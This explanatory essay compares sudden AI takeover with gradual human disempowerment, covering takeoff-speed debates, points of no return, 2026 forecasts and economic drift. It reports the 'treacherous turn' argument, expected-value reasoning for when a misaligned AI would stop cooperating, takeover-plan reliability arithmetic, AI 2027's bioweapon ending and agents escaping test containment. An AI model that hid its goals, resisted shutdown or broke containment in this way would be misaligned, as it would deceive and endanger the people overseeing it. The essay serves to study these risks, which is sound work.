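# Sudden and Gradual AI Catastrophe: How the Expected Speed of Disaster Shapes Priorities

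## What "sudden" and "gradual" mean in arguments about AI risk

A fair number of researchers and philosophers think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or permanently leave people without a say in their own future. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces this worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, and to Alan Turing, who warned of something similar in 1950. People who share the worry disagree about how quickly the catastrophe would happen. Some expect it to take days or months, while others expect it to take decades, with no obvious starting date. A government that prepares for one kind of catastrophe may be poorly prepared for the other.

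Three scenarios recur in the debate. The first is an abrupt takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive control over human affairs within a short time, against human wishes. In the usual version, a highly capable system has goals its developers never intended and may hide them until it can take control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the term in its title to describe a process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them there. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen.

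Kasirzadeh uses "accumulative risk" to describe smaller AI-caused harms that build up and weaken society. Eventually, a trigger that a stronger society would have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

"Sudden" and "gradual" can describe several different things, and much of the disagreement comes from people using the words in different senses. Classifying the takeover as "fast" and the other two scenarios as "slow" is too simple, because accumulative risk ends in a sudden collapse, and an abrupt takeover could follow decades of unremarkable progress.

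### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard early definition of an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Neither definition requires anyone to die. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live very bad lives.

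Permanent human disempowerment belongs in the same category. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining that influence. People in such a world could still be numerous, healthy and rich. The second condition is especially important because people delegate decisions all the time and usually keep some way of taking them back. Evidence that people have handed a great deal to AI therefore doesn't establish permanent disempowerment without an explanation of why they could never reverse it.

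Sienicki and Sienicki write the total probability of an existential outcome as a sum:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome with no such catastrophe)

"Catastrophe" here means a recognisable, civilisation-scale disaster. The last term is the chance of losing the future without one, which can include gradual disempowerment. To use invented numbers, if the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent and the chance that it proves existential is 20 per cent, the product is 2 per cent. Adding a 3 per cent chance of losing the future with no disaster brings the total to 5 per cent, and an analyst who looked only for disasters would miss more than half of it. Nobody knows the real numbers, but leaving out the last term assumes it is zero, and that assumption needs an argument.

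Bostrom had already classified catastrophes by how they end as much as by how fast they come. He called sudden extinction, whether from an accident or a deliberate act, a "bang". In a "crunch", human life goes on but never reaches its potential. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what was desirable. In a "whimper", a civilisation more advanced than ours arises and then evolves, gradually and irreversibly, until the things we value have all but disappeared. Today's scenarios fit these categories rather badly. Bostrom listed a badly designed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks, and a slow-building social collapse looks more like a crunch than a whimper.

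His remark about the timing of whimpers has held up better. He wrote that a whimper might take a very long time to play out and still matter for policy now, because near-term choices may put civilisation on a track that leads inevitably to one. One of his examples was a race to colonise space, in which selection favours whoever spends everything on further expansion. Such a race could be impossible to stop once it has begun, so the only workable remedy may be not to start it.

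### Four speeds

That remark already separates two things, how long a process lasts and when people lose the chance to stop it. At least four questions are worth keeping apart:

1. How fast does AI capability grow? Researchers call growth from roughly human level to far beyond it "takeoff", and they dispute how long it would last.
2. How fast does control pass out of human hands?
3. How soon does harm become visible?
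4. When does the point of no return fall, after which nobody can prevent the outcome?

Strictly speaking, the third and fourth questions are about dates, but people call a catastrophe "sudden" based on the answer to any of the four. Some invented cases show how much the answers can differ.

Suppose a laboratory's AI systems go from matching a competent engineer to outperforming every human expert in eight months. Law and habit still require a human signature on each court ruling, treatment plan and budget, and those signatures take another twenty-five years to become a formality. In this case, capability grew suddenly, but the handover of decisions to AI was gradual. If parliaments could have reversed the handover at any time in the first twenty years, the point of no return also came late.

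In a scenario where AI capability grows slowly, several states allow AI-run companies to own property in year five. These companies earn slightly more each year than human-owned ones, and they spend part of the surplus on political parties that protect their legal status. Repealing that status is easy in year five, hard in year eight and hopeless by year ten, even though people still own nine tenths of the economy then. The handover continues for another thirty years, and people get richer for most of that time. By the time harm, or even the shift in ownership, becomes visible, it is too late for repeal.

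An abrupt takeover doesn't require a sudden jump in capability either. Armies and banks could run on copies of a single model that has improved slowly for twenty years. One weekend the copies might act together and lock their operators out. Everyone would see the harm on Monday, but it may have become impossible to prevent long before. If the operators still had working off switches on Friday, the point of no return came that weekend, but if they had removed the switches in year fourteen, it came six years earlier.

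Harm can also be visible long before it is too late. AI-driven fraud and market crashes might hurt people every other year from the start, while the damage could still be repaired until the final shock. Or the weakening may go unnoticed, as in the philosopher Vredenburgh's example of financial crises, where banks lose resilience for years before a trigger exposes the loss.

The word "handover" can mislead in these cases because it suggests that AI gains whatever control people lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could lose control through AI-caused disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. For example, if forged evidence and automated lawsuits made the courts unworkable, judges would lose control of the law without any machine acquiring it. The relevant speed is how fast people lose control, whether or not anything else gains it.

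### When is it too late?

The point of no return is the most important of the four for deciding what to do, and the hardest to observe. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that people who plan careers or research around a forecast of AI takeover usually have the wrong date in mind, and that they should plan for the day when those trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly. That day could come years before AI holds any political power.

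He gave three examples. In the first, developers still keep a superhuman system confined, but nobody has solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend), rivals will soon build their own version, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In the second, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and drive a slow takeoff, earning so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. This last example requires hardly any AI capability beyond persuasion, and its point of no return comes before most of the growth in capability, the reverse of the order people tend to assume.

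Ord's view is close to this one, though his best-known wording can hide it. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a series of smaller setbacks that add up to something terrible, and he calls a true existential catastrophe the point where humanity failed. Kasirzadeh reads this as an endorsement of sudden, cataclysmic events. That reading seems too quick, because Ord explained in the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* that on his definition the catastrophe happens when humanity loses its potential, which may be well before people die. With an asteroid, it happens at the last moment when a deflection mission could still have launched, or when stockpiling food could still have helped. He treats climate change the same way, since its effects arrive long after the actions that cause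 them. A decisive event in this sense could be a missed deadline halfway through a process that lasts a century.

Ord's wording implies that there is one such moment, which is doubtful for slow processes. Kokotajlo conceded that influence might drain away over several years, and that the loss may have begun already. One way to make the problem precise is to define p(t) as the chance of catastrophe if people make their best effort from date t onwards. For the asteroid, p(t) stays low and then jumps to nearly 1 when the launch window closes. For a slow loss of influence, it might climb from 0.2 to 0.95 over twenty years, and then "the" point of no return is a convention, like the day on which a person becomes old. This changes the practical lesson slightly, because acting before the jump is all that matters in the asteroid case, whereas in a slow loss each year of delay adds to the risk and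 late action is still worth taking.

The value of p(t) also depends on whose best effort one means. Kokotajlo meant a fairly small community of people working on AI risk, and Ord meant humanity. A research field can lose its influence while parliaments and voters still have theirs, so the date for the AI risk community may well come earlier.

People also might not know when they had passed it. Greaves imagines an observer writing shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks permanent. The observer cannot be certain that it is, because the regime might still fall. If "existential catastrophe" means an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, only later events can show whether one has happened. Greaves therefore leans towards definitions that use expected value, which people can at least estimate at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)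 notes a similar technical problem: AI capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand, which makes it difficult to tell when a system has crossed a danger threshold, even if experts had agreed on one.

### "Loss of control" in policy documents

Policy documents mostly use the phrase "loss of control" instead, which blurs the four speeds further. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes, applied the phrase to AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This description does not specify how quickly control is lost. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the same edition distinguished active loss of control, where AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, from passive loss of control, where people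 delegate important decisions because of competition or trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers both, and adds gradual, systemic change as another route to loss of control.

Both active and passive loss of control can be fast or slow. An AI system could undermine its overseers gradually over years, and a frightened government could delegate its air defences to AI in an afternoon. *Signals in the Noise* describes an older habit of treating loss of control as a threshold event, in which people either control the system or do not. The paper instead treats it as something that varies in severity and over time.

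In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) place twelve published scenarios on scales of severity and persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. Neither scale measures speed, and the paper leaves out human disempowerment because its nature is uncertain. Its most useful idea about timing is the "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access, permissions and capability for a malfunction to cause a loss of control. Society could enter that state gradually over many years, and the loss of control could then happen within a day. The state is not yet a point of no return, since Stix and colleagues think careful governance and monitoring might prevent the loss of control indefinitely.

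### Forecasts and framings

So far speed has been a claim about the world. "AI systems will take control within a year of reaching human level" is a forecast, and evidence for or against it comes from capability trends, how quickly firms and governments adopt AI, and how well institutions can reverse a mistake. Speed is also a way of presenting a risk. In the invented case of the AI-run companies, a campaigner could truthfully say either that it will be too late in ten years or that people will lose their economic influence little by little over the next forty years. Both statements describe the same forecast but frame its speed differently. Finding out which one makes readers more worried, or more willing to pay for prevention, would require experiments on readers, and the results would not show whether the forecast is correct.

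A vivid story feels likely. Bostrom called this "good-story bias": if people's sense of what is realistic comes from films and novels, they will overrate dangers that make a good plot. The bias can also make people neglect sudden catastrophes. Bostrom's example of a boring, neglected scenario was humankind going extinct suddenly and without warning, which would leave a story's heroes with nothing to do.

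In the interview, Ord's rough estimates put the existential risk over the next hundred years at one in a million from asteroids and comets and one in ten thousand from supervolcanoes, which is a hundred times higher. Yet asteroids are much better known, and Ord thought that two Hollywood films and the comet that struck Jupiter had helped to secure public support for tracking them. His interviewer wondered whether supervolcanoes make worse films because no crew can fly out to stop one, and Ord agreed that this was possible. Both dangers strike suddenly, so a difference in speed cannot explain why asteroids get more attention, and by Ord's estimates supervolcanoes are the greater risk.

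## The case for preparing for an abrupt takeover

The fear of an abrupt takeover is older than modern AI. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human ability far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since the 2000s that such a machine would be lethal unless its makers solved alignment first. Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares applied the argument to large language models, which did not exist when Bostrom wrote, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

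Some of the people who build these models now hold a similar view. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. (Franzen himself worries more about people using AI to oppress each other.) The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Hubinger's estimate is a personal guess, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check it against, so the argument behind it matters more.

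### From automated research to a takeover

The argument begins with AI systems taking over AI research. Bostrom defined the speed of improvement as the skilled effort going into making a system smarter, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. While people do the research, that effort grows only as fast as companies can hire and train them. Once AI does it, each improvement also adds to the effort behind the next one, so progress speeds up unless the problems get harder just as quickly. Bostrom thought the takeoff might last decades, months, or, in the extreme case, hours.

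Next, AI systems improve faster than people's ability to oversee them. Developers do not write a system's goals directly. A "goal" here means an outcome that the system's actions steadily push towards, and it need not involve feelings or consciousness. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system scores well in training, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to growing something rather than building it. Many different goals could produce the same good scores. Developers can test for the wrong goals, but the tests get harder to run as the work becomes too advanced for people to follow, and a company that produces a new generation every few weeks has little time to study each one.

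A system with the wrong goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak. Bostrom pointed out that almost any goal is easier to reach if a system has more resources and isn't switched off, so systems with very different goals could all benefit from taking power. A weak system that tried would fail, and its developers would retrain it. A system that understood this would cooperate until it could win. Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

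The last step in the argument is that nobody gets a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach once it is in flight. Everything developers learn about alignment comes from systems too weak to take over, and they must then apply it to a system that is strong enough. If a method fails at that point, the people who would normally fix it have already lost control.

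People who doubt each of the four steps can still want to prepare, because the overall risk can be serious. As an invented example, if each step had a 50 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be about 41 per cent.

People who take the danger seriously disagree about how to prepare for it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of more advanced AI, and some people conclude from the fourth step that researchers should work on abrupt risks first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks for much less. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) wrote that "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks, could be as little as one or two years away,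 or considerably further. He favoured limited rules for now and thought that much more significant action should wait for stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger", partly because regulations often backfire when nobody can say precisely what they should prevent. His plan depends on that evidence arriving in time, which it might not if a misaligned system would hide its misalignment until it could win.

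### How smooth progress could end in a sudden takeover

A takeover attempt can come abruptly even if capability grows steadily. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to a misaligned system, a failed one is worth nothing, and carrying on as an obedient tool is worth 0.6. If its chance of success is p, an attempt has an expected value of p, so the system does better by behaving well as long as p is below 0.6. If p rises from zero by one percentage point a month, the developers will see five years of perfect behaviour and then an attack, even though the system changed no more in that month than in any other.

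The same calculation reveals a weakness in the argument. AI companies replace their models often, and a system that expects to be retired soon may have very little to gain by waiting. If continuing to operate is worth only 0.05 to it, it should attempt a takeover even when the odds are very poor, and people would probably catch it and be warned. Defenders of the argument can reply that a system might leave the takeover to its successors if it expected them to share its goals, or if it could influence how developers train them. That is possible, but it would require more from the system than patience.

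Long plans also have thresholds, where an improvement that looks modest on a test of single steps turns a hopeless plan into a good one. If a takeover requires 50 steps and failing any of them ruins it, a system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds in about 0.5 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds in 8 per cent, and at 99 per cent in 61 per cent. Real plans allow some mistakes and offer more than one route, so the success rate would rise less steeply, but still not in a straight line.

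Many AI systems could also act at once. Amodei's powerful AI would run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed and able to cooperate with the others. Copies of one model share the flaws its training produced. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how this might end in a "correlated automation failure". A war or a serious cyberattack would disrupt ordinary life and some automated systems would behave badly, then others that used to be reliable would follow because they no longer benefit from cooperating. People would lose control of the systems very quickly, even though the systems had spread through society over many years.

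There is now some evidence that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) exceed their instructions. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) reports three major incidents by early September 2026 in which agents got out of the closed test environments meant to contain them. It objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person with motives. The incidents show that containment can fail, but they are much weaker evidence for years of patient concealment, because people noticed them. They might be the early warnings that, according to the argument, we shouldn't count on getting, although an agent that successfully concealed its behaviour would not be among the reported incidents.

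### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff speed

Christiano and Yudkowsky both think AI could take over, but they have disagreed for years about what the world would look like beforehand. Christiano proposed in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a takeoff counts as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be the most abrupt economic change in history, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

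Paul Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build one that is slightly worse. Companies would already be using that very valuable system, so the better one would add only a little to changes already under way. Yudkowsky thought that some thresholds matter too much for progress to be this smooth. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the Moon. A nuclear pile dies down if each fission triggers slightly less than one further fission, but runs away if each triggers slightly more than one. He also expected regulation and habit to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, so life could look fairly ordinary until near the end.

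Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding short-term predictions on which they differed, but in 2021 they found one. Christiano gave an AI system about an 8 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is a small amount of evidence for a dispute this large.

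The other evidence is mixed. As Christiano expected, AI companies earn enormous revenue from systems that are far from taking over. Measured capability has also followed fairly steady trends, which people can mistake for leaps if they use the wrong scale. Todd (2026) admits to making this mistake in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. On the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, going from 10 to 20 per cent is the same size of step as going from 2 to 4. However, Todd finds no large effects on economic output or employment so far, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation of an ordinary-looking economy. Christiano's four-year doubling could still come first, so the test has no result yet.

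The dispute matters for preparation mainly because it concerns how much warning people would get. A slow takeoff would give governments some years of obvious upheaval to act, but it would not make them safe. In 2023 Christiano still put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The most detailed recent account of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had turned out to be a "basically reasonable history" of the next four years, though as a co-author of the scenario he is not an independent judge.

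In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027 and most of its AI research later that year. Hundreds of thousands of copies of one model then make about a year's worth of progress every week. The company finds signs that the model is misaligned, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and regains control. In the other, it keeps racing against China, and officials hand more and more power to AI systems that seem loyal and useful. In 2030, more than two years after people's last good chance to prevent it, those systems suddenly kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

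The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (January 2026) reported that the group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. Three months after that model came out, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

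The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), puts real progress at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The forecasters also list what they got wrong. China has not merged its AI projects, which it does by mid-2026 in the scenario. Real AI companies are less secure than the scenario's OpenBrain, and the results of the survey the forecasters chose to measure public attention to AI have hardly changed.

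Kokotajlo's preferred method puts the arrival of an Automated Coder in the first half of 2028. He estimates that AI makes software engineers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them twenty times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from mid-2026. The date depends heavily on the starting point. If AI makes engineers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the gain would need almost nine doublings and the date would move to about 2030.

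He is somewhat reassured that three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. They now forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention. Their model also now includes the time needed to train new systems before software improvements take effect, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

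### How much AI research AI was doing in 2026

The takeover argument depends on AI automating AI research, and by late 2026 OpenAI had published data on this from its own work in *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

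Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over those months. The average also combines very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement. When they sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them, but they said an AI tool had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

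The Rundown AI reports two more measurements of AI research at Anthropic. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means doing most of a task under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably caused most of the increase. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

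A rate of 1.9 is an acceleration, but it is far short of a year of progress every week. A simple model shows how the first could lead to the second. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times, so most of the speed-up comes when AI takes over the last few tasks. Experiments also take time and computing power, which lowers the real ceiling. Still, the tasks AI is slowest to take over deserve the closest watch, and research judgement, where OpenAI's staff still find fault with the agents, may be one of them.

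In Todd's scoring of forecasts about AI progress more broadly, the general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 94 per cent in September 2026. In December 2024 the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that it seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

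These results are strong evidence against one old objection, that today's methods would soon stall or could never produce original research. They are weaker evidence about a takeover. Test results and revenue are easy to measure, so people can forecast and score them, and AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. Winning a political struggle or hiding from investigators for years gives no such feedback.

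### Slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They think development and adoption can only happen so fast, because organisations change slowly, mistakes in medicine or transport can kill people, and some knowledge only comes from trying things in the real world.

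The economic evidence supports them fairly well. Besides the missing effects on output and jobs, Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than most forecasters expected but still a small share. According to a summary in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), an October 2026 study found that coding agents wrote more code without producing more finished software, because people still had to review it all.

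A defender of the takeover argument can accept all of this. Automated research needs only one company to adopt AI quickly, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not delay it. AI companies adopt AI faster than anyone else. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices.

Physical constraints might slow the takeover itself. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, and a brilliant system in a data centre still depends on people to supply its electricity and replace its chips. If it killed them too early, it would destroy itself. It could wait for people to build enough robots, as the system in *AI 2027* does, but this slow preparation would give people more time to notice the takeover and more chances to interrupt it.

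Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give important powers to a system that had not first proved itself in less important jobs. But a system that hid its aims and waited for its chance would pass every trial. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They think defenders can inspect a model's inner workings and use other AI systems to help. The two sides' main disagreement is over whether that inspection works well enough on systems smarter than the inspectors, and no figure about the speed of research can settle it.

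### Unreliable agents

Skorburg (2026) makes a narrower objection in *Will AI Harm Us?*. Several imaginable routes to a takeover, such as running a criminal organisation for years without getting caught or breaking into every computer on Earth at once, all require AI systems reliable enough to carry them out. A system that succeeds at a task 80 per cent of the time has a 99.8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only a 41 per cent chance of succeeding all four times. Skorburg thinks test scores hide this difference.

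His evidence is quite strong for ordinary work. The best models got real tax problems right 78 per cent of the time on one attempt, but only 29 per cent of the time on five attempts in a row. On a set of realistic office projects, the leading model met every requirement on just 3 per cent of them. A study of 15 models found that large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Companies seem to know this, because 68 per cent of the working agents in another study took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

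The tax figures also suggest a way round the problem. Multiplying 0.78 by itself five times gives 0.29, as one would expect if the mistakes were more or less random. Random mistakes are the easiest to correct. A system that ran five copies and took the majority answer would be right about 93 per cent of the time. This only helps with steps that a system can rehearse or check in private, because a bungled bribe or break-in may alert people immediately. It would also fail if all the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

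Reliability is also improving, at least in software. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Even slow improvement is only partly reassuring, because in the 50-step plan above most of the danger appears as reliability at each step rises from 95 to 99 per cent. Skorburg's objection is a good reason to doubt that the agents of 2026 could take over, but a much weaker reason to delay preparing for their successors.

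Skorburg agrees that the gap between capability and reliability will close, but he worries more about how people will close it than about a takeover. He thinks they will rebuild their own work around AI and hand over decisions in ways they cannot easily reverse.

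## The case for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe what might happen if a whole society reorganized around AI in this way. In their scenario, companies, governments and individuals replace people with AI because it works better or costs less, and the combined effect is that people no longer control the direction of society.

Kulveit and colleagues think governments and markets serve people tolerably well more because they cannot run without people than because of voting, law and consumer choice. This dependence is less visible than those other causes, which get most of the credit. A company needs workers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a newspaper or a religion needs human attention. Their leaders therefore have some reason to keep ordinary people alive and willing to cooperate, whatever they think of them.

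The argument has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
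4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can worsen the others.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which is hard to test because no society has ever run without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But they argue that even those states depended on people, which left some people with influence and eventually brought down regimes that couldn't meet basic needs.

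Pensioners are an obvious counterexample, since they do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. A defender of the claim can answer that pensioners vote, have working relatives and live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. That is true, but it also means that a group can keep its influence long after anyone needs its labour, at least while other people's labour still matters.

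### The economy

A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and can pay for it because other people pay for the customer's own work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. These figures overlap because workers spend their wages. People therefore do most of the buying and a large part of the producing. If AI did the producing, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers.

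The 60 per cent figure looks less stable than it did. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.0 per cent of the value of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts the share at 63.9 per cent in early 2000. The series covers businesses that produce about three quarters of GDP, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure from Kulveit and colleagues. The decline is also poor evidence that AI has begun to disempower anyone, because, as GDN Online reports, the share has been falling for decades as unions weakened and manufacturers moved jobs abroad. But it does suggest that workers' share of business income can fall by more than ten percentage points within a generation while ordinary political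 life goes on.

Several pressures push companies to replace people with AI. A firm that waits for a manager to approve each purchase may lose business to one that lets AI decide. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers also have to follow minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for their staff, but few comparable rules apply to AI. Students who think a profession will disappear don't train for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

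People might not recognize the early stages of their replacement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less faithfully, human influence could start to decline while every job still has a person in it. Wages could also mislead people. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI automates the first tasks, then collapse before it has automated the last ones.

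"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, or even get richer from dividends and government payments, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Most economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as building computing centres for purposes no human cares about. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy. AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy, or food suppliers could close because selling to humans was no longer profitable. Some goods might stay cheap, so a family could have plenty of entertainment but be unable to afford a home.

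*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios take uninterrupted AI progress for granted. This assumption matters because if AI did 95 per cent of all work but could never do the rest, and the rest was essential, the people who did it could demand high pay or halt the economy by striking. The case for gradual disempowerment is compatible with slow progress, but it depends on AI eventually outperforming people at nearly everything, including physical work.

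### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition between ideas, habits and stories. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and currencies do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, both kinds have needed living people to sustain them. A belief that ruined every community that held it would tend to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep such a belief circulating without those communities.

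People have good reasons to let AI into their culture. A chatbot can offer patience and affection at any hour, and AI can tailor a story or a lesson to one person for almost nothing. Once enough conversation goes through AI, avoiding it may become as impractical as going to court without a lawyer. Societies took years to develop defences against spam and online radicalisation, and AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them.

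The paper's best example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material entered later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly. Kulveit and colleagues see Sydney as an early example of a cultural pattern that survives partly because machines reproduce it easily. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney interesting, and developers now usually train their models not to imitate it. The case shows that AI can feed its quirks back into culture, but not that culture can do without people.

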